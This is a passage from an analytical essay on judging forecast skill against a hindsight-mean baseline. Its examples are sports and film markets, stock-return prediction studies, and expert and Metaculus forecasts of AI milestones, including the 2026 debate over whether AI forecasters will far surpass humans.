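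The mix of films also raises the film model's score a lot, just as pooling two islands with different climates raised the scores of forecasters who knew only the climates. Alexander notes that an independent film might open on three screens and a Disney blockbuster on ten thousand. Distributors and cinemas choose the number of screens partly by how many viewers they expect, so this "simple" model already uses a professional forecast. If we kept only the large releases, their log revenues had a standard deviation of 0.8, and the errors stayed the same, HSX's S would be 0.34 and the model's 0.26, and the market's advantage would look much more impressive.

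### Lopsided games

The NFL tries to keep its teams evenly matched, for example by capping salaries. Goel and colleagues recognized that this might make the baseline look better than it would elsewhere, because the baseline does worst when one side is a clear favourite. They therefore repeated the test on the 37% of games in which a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 played one that had lost at least 9.

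| Forecast | RMS error, all games | S | RMS error, lopsided games | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.5 | 0 | 15.1 | 0 |
| Win-loss model | 13.7 | 0.11 | 13.5 | 0.20 |
| Probability Sports | 13.4 | 0.15 | 13.4 | 0.21 |
| Las Vegas | 13.3 | 0.16 | 13.2 | 0.24 |
| TradeSports | 13.3 | 0.16 | 13.0 | 0.26 |

The win-loss model's RMS error hardly changed, but its S nearly doubled because the games were more predictable and the model used the information that made them so.

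The test supports Goel and colleagues' view that simple methods capture most of what is predictable. In lopsided games, the model reduced the baseline's error by 1.6 points and the Las Vegas market reduced it by another 0.3, about a fifth as much. In all games, the market added half as much as the model had. Alexander wasn't convinced, because he thinks forecasts of politics and international affairs show that sport really is harder to predict. He may be right about how predictable sport is, but the lopsided games weaken his argument that the market added a lot to the model.

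### Can AI forecasters go far beyond the best humans?

The old results became part of a new argument in July 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reported that AI systems were close to the best human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and would be well ahead within a year if their steady improvement continued. He also quoted the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They think people are already near the limit set by "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody could have foreseen.

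Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, replied in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He expects AI to become only slightly better than the best humans at forecasting. He argues that most forecasts people care about are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. Small details in a chaotic system can change the result, and intelligence can't supply details that nobody has observed. A game between two top teams is roughly a coin flip, and extra research adds very little.

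Reeves doesn't think this makes AI less important. He expects it to become far better than people at most other things. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. S_max for predicting the winner of Candy Land is zero, so a poor score there is no evidence about the player's intelligence. He limits his claim to the next couple of years and says an actual superintelligence might be different.

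The weather comparison can support either side. In a comment at Astral Codex Ten, a writer who appears to be Alexander accepts that nobody can forecast the weather six months ahead. He adds that six-day forecasts are now possible and much better than in 1990, and that forecasters can predict some broad features of the climate, such as a strong El Niño, months in advance. So forecasting has a limit, but people may still be far from it.

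In his fuller reply in August, Alexander gave about a 70% chance that AI would go far beyond top humans. His main argument is that sport is a bad guide to other subjects. Leagues use drafts and salary caps to keep results uncertain, because nobody would watch a sport with a predictable winner. Even the best team in a league might lose to the worst in one game out of ten. Some geopolitical questions are easier, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, which should get a probability of 1% or less.

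He supports this with Brier scores. In football, the markets beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04, while professional forecasters on Metaculus beat the simple reference by 0.13. He concludes that the professionals removed three times as much uncertainty as the football study suggests exists.

The comparison is unclear because 50% is a weak baseline. In football, knowing that home teams win 58% of games accounts for about 0.006 of the gap. The effect could be much larger on Metaculus. If its gap of 0.13 is also measured from 50%, the professionals' Brier score is 0.12. If 30% of the questions resolved yes, the mean-prediction baseline would score 0.21 and the professionals' S would be 0.43. If only 20% did, the baseline would score 0.16 and S would be 0.25. Geopolitics would still look more predictable than football, but by a smaller margin.

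Alexander also made three rough estimates of how good AI forecasters could become. He used a Metaculus scale on which human professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100:

- If AI improves on the best humans by as much as the markets in the 2010 paper improved on simple models, it reaches 56.
- If it improves by as much as the forecasting team Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, the small group with the best records, it reaches 65.
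- If people are as far from perfect forecasting as the best chess players seem to be from perfect chess, it reaches 85.

He admits that he guessed some of the inputs. To show what the scores mean, he imagines events that will happen but that a prediction market gives a 50% chance. The three AI forecasters would give these events average probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%.

We can convert these averages into S if we assume that the AI is perfectly calibrated and that half of the questions with a market probability of 50% resolve yes. If v is the variance of the AI's forecasts, its average forecast for the events that happen is 0.5 + 2v, and its S against the market's 50% is 4v. The three values of S are therefore 0.08, 0.12 and 0.24, and the reductions in RMS error are about 4%, 6% and 13%.

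The first two reductions are about as large as the ones in the 2010 paper. If AI stopped there, Reeves could call it slightly superhuman and Alexander could be pleased, since he says that even 4 percentage points would be useful to him. They disagree more clearly about the third estimate, which is also the hardest to justify. The gap between a chess champion and perfect play is weak evidence of how much information the world contains about next year's wars and elections.

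Alexander suggests that some questions are the opposite of a football game. For example, someone who fully understood AI and economics might know almost everything needed to predict whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. That may be true, but this question has only one outcome, which can't show whether a confident forecaster understood the subject or was lucky.

### What the results of 2026 add

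In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster who works with one of the AI companies describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches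 than strict tests.

These results fit both sides' predictions, because Reeves also expected AI to overtake people slightly. A clear lead over market prices would be better evidence for Alexander. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) looked for such a lead among the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, who could see the current market price for some questions. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better after a correction for 527 tests. That favours Reeves for now, although such a large correction makes a small real advantage hard to detect.

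### What thousands of games make possible

The football markets' S of 0.16 is low, but we can be certain it is above zero because it comes from thousands of nearly independent games. With fewer games, the same forecasters could have looked excellent or worthless. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.40, normally distributed errors, and unbiased forecasts with the ideal spread.

| Number of games | Where r would fall 95% of the time | Chance that S is below zero |
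|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.31 to 0.82 | about 40% |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 | about 10% |
| 256 (one regular season) | 0.29 to 0.50 | below 0.1% |
| 7,152 | 0.38 to 0.42 | practically zero |

Over ten games, then, the best forecasters in the study would do worse than the hindsight mean about four times in ten.

In a more predictable domain, fewer outcomes are enough to show that a forecast beats the baseline. With a true correlation of 0.94, ten films would usually give an r between 0.76 and 0.99, enough to show that HSX was far better than the baseline. But even 97 films may be too few to show that HSX was better than the simple model. If the errors are normally distributed, a 6% gap between the two methods would be clearly more than chance only if their errors had a correlation above about 0.95. The 3% gap in football is much more reliable, because there are over seventy times as many games as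 films.

Large samples also let researchers check why a score is high or low. The lopsided games made up 37% of the football data, or about 2,600 games. The same share of ten outcomes would be about four, far too few for a separate check.

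## Stock returns: a mean known in advance and overlapping outcomes

Finance researchers score forecasts of stock returns against a mean known in advance, because an investor could have used it instead of a more sophisticated method. On each forecast date, they average all the returns so far and use that average as the baseline forecast for the next period. They call the resulting S the out-of-sample R-squared.

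Forecasts of stock returns usually target the equity premium, which is the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) reports that the American premium averaged 4.85% a year from 1872 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.79%. Returns vary so much that even an average over 50 years has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The historical average is therefore a less accurate baseline than the hindsight mean, and we can calculate by how much.

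### The price of foresight

Suppose the outcomes are independent and have true mean μ and variance V. Someone who knows μ and always forecasts it has an expected MSE of V.

The hindsight mean of n outcomes does better. As shown earlier, any other constant adds its squared distance from their average, ȳ, to the MSE. For the constant μ, this means

MSE of the hindsight mean = MSE of always saying μ − (ȳ − μ)²

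An average of n independent outcomes has variance V/n around μ, so the last term is V/n on average. The hindsight mean's expected MSE is therefore V − V/n, or V(n − 1)/n.

A mean calculated in advance from m past outcomes predicts new outcomes less accurately than μ does. It differs from μ by an amount with variance V/m. This difference is independent of the new outcomes, which each have variance V, so the prediction error has variance V + V/m = V(1 + 1/m).

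With five outcomes, the hindsight mean has an expected MSE of 0.8V. A forecaster who predicts the true mean has an expected MSE of V, which is 1.25 times as large, so S is about −0.25. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Outcomes scored (n) | S for the true mean | S for the mean of 20 past outcomes | S for the mean of 5 past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.50 |
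| 10 | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| 20 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.21 |

These figures compare expected MSEs, and S for a single set of five outcomes can differ greatly from them. If the outcomes are normally distributed, a forecaster who knows the true mean has a median S of −0.14 but an average S of −0.50, because the five outcomes sometimes fall close together and make the baseline's error tiny.

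Comparing forecasts with the hindsight mean can also hide real skill. A forecaster whose MSE is 20% below V would only tie with the hindsight mean of five outcomes. The football markets had an S of 0.16 over thousands of games, but in a test of only five games, their expected MSE would be 5% higher than the hindsight mean's.

The formula for the advance mean assumes that past outcomes had the same true mean as the new ones. If the mean has since shifted by d, the advance mean's expected MSE rises by d². An advance mean from a period of slow change can therefore be very easy to beat in a period of fast change.

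### Most predictors failed

By the early 2000s, many finance researchers believed they could predict the equity premium from variables such as dividends, earnings and interest rates. Welch and Goyal tested these variables using data up to 2005 and the same method for each. For each year, they fitted a straight line to the past relation between a variable and the next year's premium, used the line to make a forecast, and compared its error with that of the historical average. Forecasts began 20 years after the start of each variable's data.

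Of the 19 annual models that an investor could have used at the time, only two had a lower RMS error than the historical average, and only one of those was better by a statistically significant amount. That model used the share of stock in companies' new issues of stock and debt, and its RMS error was 0.30 percentage points lower. In an early draft, Welch and Goyal had made the stronger claim that no variable would have helped an investor.

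The table shows some of their results in percent. The last two columns show S after a deduction for the number of fitted coefficients. Without the deduction, S for the investment-capital ratio over all years is slightly above zero.

| Variable | Fit to the whole record | Forecasts, all years | Forecasts, last 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2 | −1.7 | −29.3 |
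| Investment-capital ratio | 6.6 | −1.8 | −18.0 |
| Stock's share of new issues | 9.2 | 2.0 | −15.3 |
| Consumption-wealth measure, built with later data | 15.7 | 16.8 | 7.6 |
| Consumption-wealth measure, built with past data only | | −4.3 | −12.4 |

The last two rows show how much a forecast can gain from hindsight. Both use a measure that combines consumption, wealth and income, with weights estimated from data. The measure easily beat the historical average when Welch and Goyal estimated the weights from the whole record, but did worse than the average when they used only the data available at each date.

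Using more variables didn't help. A regression on nearly all of them together fitted the whole record well, scoring 13.8%, but its forecasts scored −139%. It had so many coefficients to estimate that it fitted chance patterns in the past data.

Many models also owed their apparent success to the recession of 1973–75, after the oil shock. Welch and Goyal didn't want to dismiss those years, since predicting a crash is valuable, but they pointed out that the years in which the models predicted well were consecutive and didn't look like independent successes.

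### The reply and the later re-examination

In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2008) replied that no sensible investor would have followed these regressions blindly. In the early 1930s, for example, stocks were cheap relative to earnings, which in theory leads to high returns. But the regression had estimated the relation with the wrong sign, so it forecast a negative premium.

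They added two rules. If a coefficient had the wrong sign, the investor would use the historical average instead. If a forecast of the premium was negative, the investor would replace it with zero. They tested 12 predictors on monthly returns up to 2005, starting in 1927 where the data allowed. Five of the 12 beat the historical average without the rules, and eight did with both. The highest score was only 0.55%, for the Treasury bill rate. A stricter version, which took all its coefficients from a theory of stock valuation rather than from past returns, scored between 0.24% and 0.97%.

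The choice of test greatly affects these results. For annual forecasts from the dividend-price ratio, Campbell and Thompson report a score of 5.5% even without the rules, while Welch and Goyal report −2.1%. Campbell and Thompson started the forecasts decades later, didn't take logarithms of returns, and scored overlapping years, with one beginning each month. But Campbell and Thompson's score for the same forecasts from 1980 to 2005 was −16%, much like Welch and Goyal's for the last 30 years.

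Welch and Goyal accepted that investors might reasonably rule out negative forecasts. They repeated the monthly test with Campbell and Thompson's rules and found five variables worth considering, but none of the five had beaten the historical average over the last 30 years. An investor would also have needed to know in advance which variables would work. The rules themselves involve some hindsight, because Campbell and Thompson describe the expected sign of each coefficient as the one estimated over the full sample.

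The two sides also disagreed about what a bad score proves. Campbell and Thompson's earlier draft, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, argues that a variable that truly predicts returns is quite likely to have a long run of bad forecasts. Welch and Goyal answered that if the problem were too little data, forecasts should have improved as the data accumulated, but they got worse. This is a good argument that the relations were not simply stable and hard to estimate, but it doesn't rule out that some were real and later disappeared.

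Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, returned to the question with data to the end of 2021. They tested the 17 original variables and 29 newer ones from 26 papers published after the first study. More than a third of the newer variables no longer fitted the whole record significantly, and half of the rest forecast poorly, which leaves at most about ten of the 29. Only a few variables performed reasonably well on both tests, even though the test periods included the years in which researchers had first discovered them.

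### How a tiny score can be worth money

One of Campbell and Thompson's monthly forecasts, based on the ratio of ten-year average earnings to prices, has an S of 0.43%, so it reduces RMS error by only about 0.2%. Campbell and Thompson show that it could still increase an investor's average excess return (the return minus the interest rate) by about a third.

An investor who knows only the average premium holds the same share of stocks every month. One who also has a forecast holds more when the forecast is high and less when it is low. What matters is how large S is compared with the squared Sharpe ratio, where the Sharpe ratio is the average premium divided by its standard deviation:

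proportional gain in average return ≈ S / (Sharpe ratio)²

The monthly Sharpe ratio for American stocks since 1871 is 0.108, and its square is about 1.2%. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 gives a gain of 36%, which is about 1.7 percentage points a year for a moderately risk-averse investor. The gain is so large because the average monthly return from holding stocks without any forecast is only about a tenth of the standard deviation of those returns.

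Part of the gain compensates the investor for taking more risk, and the formula ignores trading costs. Welch and Goyal found that some strategies made money in the test mainly because they held more stocks in a century when stocks did well. The official statistics behind one version of the consumption-wealth measure also come out a month or two late, and a one-month delay turned the investor's gain of 0.06% a month into a loss of 0.12%.

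The same reasoning makes a high S suspicious, because it would imply implausibly large profits. This argument applies only to forecasts that people can trade on.

A small S can be valuable long before anyone can be sure it is real. An S of 0.43% requires a correlation of at least 0.066. A correlation of that size would be two standard errors above zero only after about 900 independent months, or 75 years.

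### Sixty years hold twelve five-year returns

Forecasts for longer periods seem more successful. In one set of results from an influential textbook, the R-squared of regressions on dividends rises from at most 2% for monthly returns to 14% for two-year returns and 26% for four-year returns. But longer periods leave fewer outcomes to test the forecasts against.

Sixty years contain only twelve separate five-year returns. Researchers often start a new five-year return every month, which gives 661 returns, but two that start a month apart share 59 of their 60 months. If monthly returns are independent, the average of all 661 is only as precise as the average of about 11.4 independent five-year returns. This effective number of outcomes is slightly below twelve because months near the start and end of the record appear in fewer of the overlapping returns.

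Like a common shock, overlap increases the value of foresight, because n in the formula for the hindsight mean becomes the effective number of outcomes. Forecasting the true mean would give an S of about −0.10 on these 661 returns, compared with −0.002 on 661 independent outcomes.

Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw showed in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (2008) that overlap can make prediction seem more successful over longer periods even when nothing is predictable. The dividend yield, for example, changes slowly, with a correlation of about 0.95 between one year and the next. When returns are unpredictable, the estimated effects of the yield on one-year and two-year returns have a correlation of 0.99, and the estimated effects on one-year and five-year returns have a correlation of 0.94. The long-period regressions are therefore almost the same test as the one-year regression.

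Suppose one unusually good year follows a high dividend yield. That year appears in only one of the one-year returns but in five of the overlapping five-year returns. The yield was probably high in the surrounding years too, so all five look like evidence that a high yield leads to high returns.

Boudoukh and colleagues tested this in a 2005 working version of their paper, using 100,000 simulated histories of 75 years each in which dividend yields had no power to predict returns. In about two thirds of them, the estimated effect grew steadily, in one direction or the other, as the period lengthened from one year to five. Among the histories with a one-year R-squared above 0.5%, the five-year R-squared was on average 4.6 times as large. In the real data, it was 4.0 times as large, at 20.8% compared with 5.2%.

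Returns may still be predictable. When Boudoukh and colleagues tested all five periods together, they found significant results for two measures of how much stock companies were issuing, but not for the dividend yield. The later *Long-Horizon Predictability* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2019) concludes that overlapping returns add only marginal benefit and that the usual corrections for overlap leave results looking far too significant.

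Welch and Goyal's most promising five-year model gives a small example of the problem. It used companies' investment relative to their capital, and much of its success came from predicting the stock market's fall after 2000. These are the six forecasts they print, on a log scale on which 0.30 is a gain of about 35%:

| Years | Outcome | Historical average | Investment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
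| 1997–2001 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 1998–2002 | −0.23 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 1999–2003 | −0.19 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| 2000–2004 | −0.25 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| 2001–2005 | −0.08 | 0.34 | −0.06 |

The model's S looks excellent, at 0.78 against the historical average and 0.55 against the hindsight mean, but the table contains only two separate periods, 1996–2000 and 2001–2005. The historical average was closer in the first and the model in the second. Welch and Goyal were also reluctant to recommend the model on so few observations.

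### Testing a difference in accuracy

A formal test starts with the difference in squared error for each outcome:

difference = (baseline's error)² − (forecast's error)²

The average of these differences is the baseline's MSE minus the forecaster's. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995 to divide this average by its standard error, with an allowance for dependence among the differences. If each outcome spans h periods and a new one starts every period, the squared standard error is

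(c₀ + 2c₁ + 2c₂ + … + 2cₕ₋₁) / n

Here c₀ is the variance of the differences, c₁ is the covariance between neighbouring differences, c₂ is the covariance between differences two periods apart, and so on. Positive covariances make the standard error larger. In a long record, chance would not usually produce a result above about 2. A later correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold shrinks the result when the record is short.

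The test needs a further change when the models are nested, meaning that one contains the other. A regression on the dividend yield, for example, becomes the historical average if its slope is zero. If the yield is useless, the true slope is zero, but the estimated slope almost never is. This error adds noise to the regression's forecasts, so they should be less accurate than the average. Campbell and Thompson, citing Todd Clark and Kenneth West, note that a score of zero is therefore weak evidence that the variable does predict returns.

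The adjustment that Clark and West proposed removes the expected cost of this noise. Let e be the baseline's error, defined here as the outcome minus the forecast, and let g be the regression's forecast minus the baseline's. The regression's error is then e − g, so

e² − (e − g)² = 2eg − g²

If the variable is useless, 2eg averages zero and the regression loses by g². The adjustment adds g² back and tests whether the average of 2eg is above zero, that is, whether the regression tends to move away from the baseline in the right direction.

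The Clark-West test doesn't measure which forecast was more accurate. A forecast can pass it and still have a negative S if it moves in the right direction but too far, as did the weather forecasts whose potential skill was higher than their actual skill. Campbell and Thompson didn't use the Clark-West adjustment because they wanted to know which forecasts had been more accurate.

None of these tests works well with only a handful of outcomes. If we treat the six forecasts in the table as independent, the average difference is 2.4 standard errors above zero. Allowing for the overlap should lower this figure, but the Diebold-Mariano formula with h = 5 raises it to about 9. The formula estimates covariances from the gaps between each difference and the average of all six. Those gaps must add up to zero, so in such a short record the estimates show strong negative dependence that may not exist.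 The Harvey correction then multiplies the result by 0.24, which brings it back to about 2.2, but we can't learn much from a test that varies this much on the same six forecasts.

Welch and Goyal simulated 10,000 histories in which returns were unpredictable and checked how often forecasts did as well by chance as the real ones had, so they didn't have to rely on formulas meant for long records. But they built the simulations from decades of actual errors, which nobody has for a handful of one-off questions.

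A handful of outcomes is too few even when they are independent and we don't have to estimate dependence. We could count how often the forecaster was closer to the outcome than the baseline was. If each were equally likely to be closer, the forecaster would win four times out of four with a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6%, so even a perfect record on four questions would miss the usual 5% standard. Five wins out of five would meet it, at about 3%, but only if the outcomes were independent.

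## Yes-or-no AI milestones: the 2016 expert survey and Metaculus

Many AI forecasts give a date for a milestone, such as the year in which AI will beat the best human players at a video game. The error of such a forecast is unknown until the milestone happens, so RMS error in years can be calculated only for milestones that have already happened. Scoring only those milestones favours forecasters who gave early dates.

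### Why unmet milestones matter

Suppose AI reaches three milestones after 4, 10 and 16 years. Ana predicted 10 years for each, which is right on average, and Ben predicted 7 years for each. The table shows their MSE at three points, using only the milestones AI has reached by then.

| Scored after | Milestones reached | Ana's MSE | Ben's MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1 | 36 | 9 |
| 11 years | 2 | 18 | 9 |
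| 16 years | 3 | 24 | 33 |

Ben looks much better for over a decade, until the slowest milestone arrives. The hindsight mean doesn't help, because it changes too, from 7 years when the second milestone arrives to 10 years when the third does.

Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 Metaculus questions about when something would happen in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them early. On their own, these seven suggest that forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Dillon also checked the unresolved questions. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by then, and five of those at least 75%. Even using the lowest probability in each of his ranges, five or six of the 11 should have resolved, but only four had. Three of the other 30 questions, which had chances below 25%, also resolved. If anything, the full set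 suggests that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

### Turning dates into probabilities

The best-known set of AI milestones comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), in which 352 machine-learning researchers each answered a random subset of the questions. For each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, the survey asked how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task was feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to.

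Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, avoided the problem of unmet milestones by choosing a fixed date and working out the probability the experts had given to each milestone being met by then. Every milestone then counts as a yes or a no, even if it may be decades away. He wrote 6.5 years after the survey and subtracted the year a laboratory might need, so he used the probabilities for 5.5 years.

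He rounded these down to the nearest probability in the survey. For example, the experts' median answers for transcribing speech as well as a typical human were 5 years for a 10% chance and 10 years for a 50% chance, so he used 10%. He also used 10% for the few milestones with a chance below 10%. He then judged which milestones AI had publicly met by February 2023.

| Probability used | Milestones | Met | Total squared error |
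|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.2125, which Levermore rounds to 0.21. The score in his first version, published two days earlier, was 0.19.

### Barely better than the base rate

Levermore concluded that the experts had done a fairly good job. He pointed out that forecasting 50% for every milestone would have scored 0.25, and the experts' error was 15% lower.

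Almost all of this advantage disappears against the mean-prediction baseline. Ten of the 32 milestones were met, so the base rate is 31% and the baseline's Brier score is 0.215. S is 1 − 0.2125/0.2148, or 0.01, so the forecasts' RMS error is about 0.5% lower than the baseline's.

This base rate is a hindsight mean, which nobody knew in 2016. A forecast of 20% for each milestone would have scored 0.23, and the experts' S against that forecast is 0.07. But 50% is also a strange guess for a list that included writing a bestselling novel and proving new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals.

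The correlation between the experts' probabilities and the outcomes was 0.29, so r² in Murphy's formula is 0.08. The formula subtracts 0.05 because the probabilities averaged only 21%, and another 0.02 because they varied too much for such a low correlation.

Levermore thought that rounding down had unfairly penalized the experts. To check this, we can interpolate linearly between the survey's three dates to get a probability for each milestone at 5.5 years. The average probability rises to 29%, close to the 31% of milestones that were met, but the Brier score is 0.216 and S falls to −0.01. Interpolating improves the experts' scores on the milestones that were met but worsens them on some that weren't. For example, their probability that AI would beat the best humans at Angry Birds rises from 50% to 80%, but AI had not publicly done so.

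The experts were therefore about right on how many milestones AI would meet. Levermore estimated that they expected nine. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged the same forecasts by their median dates and found that six were too early and six too late. But to beat the hindsight mean, the experts also needed to know which milestones would come first.

### Shifted dates and shuffled forecasts

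Levermore compared the experts with imaginary groups who had given different dates. He reports that the Brier score would have been 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. Applying his rounding rule to his table gives 0.24 and 0.25 instead. Both are still worse than the experts' 0.21, but by less than he reports.

These shifts test whether the experts expected the right overall speed of progress. They leave the order of the milestones unchanged, so they barely test whether the experts knew which tasks were easier. A forecaster who had no idea which were easier could still pass by correctly predicting how many milestones would be met.

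Levermore tested the experts' ordering by randomly shuffling the forecasts among the milestones, which raised the Brier score to 0.31. Shuffling changes only the forecasts' correlation with the outcomes, because the 32 probabilities keep the same average and spread. If the experts had known nothing about which milestones would come first, their forecasts would have scored about as well as a typical shuffle.

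But 0.31 comes from a single, unlucky shuffle. Across all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts, the average score is 0.27. About 17% of shuffles score as badly as his, and about 11% do at least as well as the experts. This is some evidence that the experts knew which tasks were easier, but it isn't strong, even if we treat the 32 outcomes as independent.

The experts' mistakes also had a pattern. As Levermore notes, AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The six milestones that AI met despite a probability of 10% were writing Python code, transcribing speech, generating video from a new angle, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of difficult question. AI hadn't met four of the seven milestones with a probability of 50%: three video-game tasks and folding laundry.

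### How much depends on a few judgments

The change from 0.19 to 0.21 came from Levermore reversing two resolutions. He had first counted the milestone for the computer game StarCraft as met, but the AI system AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players and not reliably the very best. He had also counted explaining game moves as unmet, until a reader reported that ChatGPT could explain its moves in chess.

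The StarCraft change did not affect the experts' Brier score, because a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 either way. The other change raised the squared error for its milestone from 0.01 to 0.81. The number of milestones met stayed at ten, so the baseline did not change, and S fell from 0.13 to 0.01. With the original resolutions, only about 3% of shuffles would have done as well as the experts.

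Readers disputed several other resolutions. Some thought AI already wrote good high-school essays. A history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay on whaling 5 out of 9, a pass but not a high mark. Levermore later thought GPT-4 met the standard, but he left it out of the scoring. Readers also disputed whether AI translated as well as a bilingual person, whether it transcribed as well as a typical person, and whether the systems that sorted lists and wrote Python code had done so as the survey required. The table shows what happens if we change these resolutions in the final version.

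| Change | Experts' Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.01 |
| Essay or translation counts as met | 0.238 | 0.226 | −0.05 |
| Python or transcription counts as unmet | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.07 |
| StarCraft counts as met | 0.213 | 0.226 | 0.06 |
| Sorting counts as unmet | 0.213 | 0.202 | −0.05 |
| Sorting and Python both count as unmet | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0 |

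In the StarCraft and sorting rows, S changes even though the experts' own score doesn't, because changing the outcome of a 50% forecast affects S only through the base rate.

Seven milestones are disputed, including the one about explaining game moves. S is 0.27 if we resolve all seven in the experts' favour and −0.16 if we resolve them all against the experts. Levermore acknowledged this uncertainty and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met.

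Some of the uncertainty comes from the word "feasible". Levermore counted only what AI had publicly done, but a task can be feasible without anyone having tried it. Angry Birds may be an example, since it seems well suited to existing methods and no leading laboratory appears to have seriously attempted it.

The experts' score could also have been different if Levermore had used their answers to differently worded questions. When the survey asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years away. When it asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. Levermore compared ten such pairs of answers and found that asking for a probability led to later forecasts in five, earlier ones in two and no difference in three.

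### Several milestones from one release

ChatGPT came out about three months before Levermore's cut-off. Alexander reports that three judges credited it with meeting five milestones. Going by his tables, these seem to be sorting lists, explaining game moves and answering three kinds of question. Levermore credited the sorting to a different algorithm, so four milestones in his count may have depended on this one release.

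Suppose OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months later and no other system had met those four milestones first. AI would then have met six milestones by the cut-off instead of ten. The experts' Brier score would have been 0.14, a third lower, because they had given three of the four a probability of only 10%. Their error would have been 45% lower than that of always saying 50%, instead of 15% lower. S against the base rate would have risen only from 0.01 to 0.10, because the baseline's error would also have fallen. But the experts, who expected about nine milestones, would have looked too optimistic about the speed of progress. The release date of one product would have changed the conclusion, even though the experts would have known no more or less.

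The same release made a later group of experts look very inaccurate. AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly new respondents. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than this group expected and none came later. For eight of the nine, the experts had given less than a 10% chance that AI would succeed so soon. Their median forecasts for the five milestones he credits to ChatGPT ranged from about four to ten years, but ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey.

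If these five forecasts all failed because the experts didn't foresee ChatGPT, they are closer to one mistake than to five. But ChatGPT doesn't explain every error, because the 2022 group also expected AI to reach the standard of the World Series of Poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

Alexander suspects that the experts' answers reflect how hard a task sounds more than when it will happen. Researchers might say that a moderately hard problem is six years away whatever year it is. If AI solved it in 2023, those asked in 2016 would seem prescient and those asked in 2022 would seem foolish. Between the two surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later, about half the time that had passed. On this view, the 2016 survey's good calibration was partly luck, and it isn't possible to tell how much from a score at one cut-off date.

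The next survey, in 2023, again included all 32 tasks, whether or not AI had already done them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Forecasters on Metaculus choose their questions, can update their forecasts and know that the site will score them. In 2023, Metaculus published a study of its own AI questions to answer the criticism that its forecasts about AI were close to chance. The study covered 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people. Metaculus averaged each question's score over the time the question was open.

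| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | Score for 88 numerical and date questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction (the median forecaster) | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction (more weight on good past records) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Metaculus's baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus rightly argues that a score of 0.207 is better than always saying 50%, but S compares forecasts with the base rate instead. The Community Prediction has a positive S only if between 29% and 71% of the questions resolved yes. For the Metaculus Prediction, the range is 24% to 76%.

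In Dillon's earlier study, 11 of 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments resolved yes, so the baseline's Brier score is 0.196. The community's score was 0.203, so S is −0.03. These forecasts were also short-term, with a median horizon of 77 days. If 27% of Metaculus's 64 questions resolved yes, as in Dillon's set, S would be −0.05 for the Community Prediction and 0.07 for the Metaculus Prediction.

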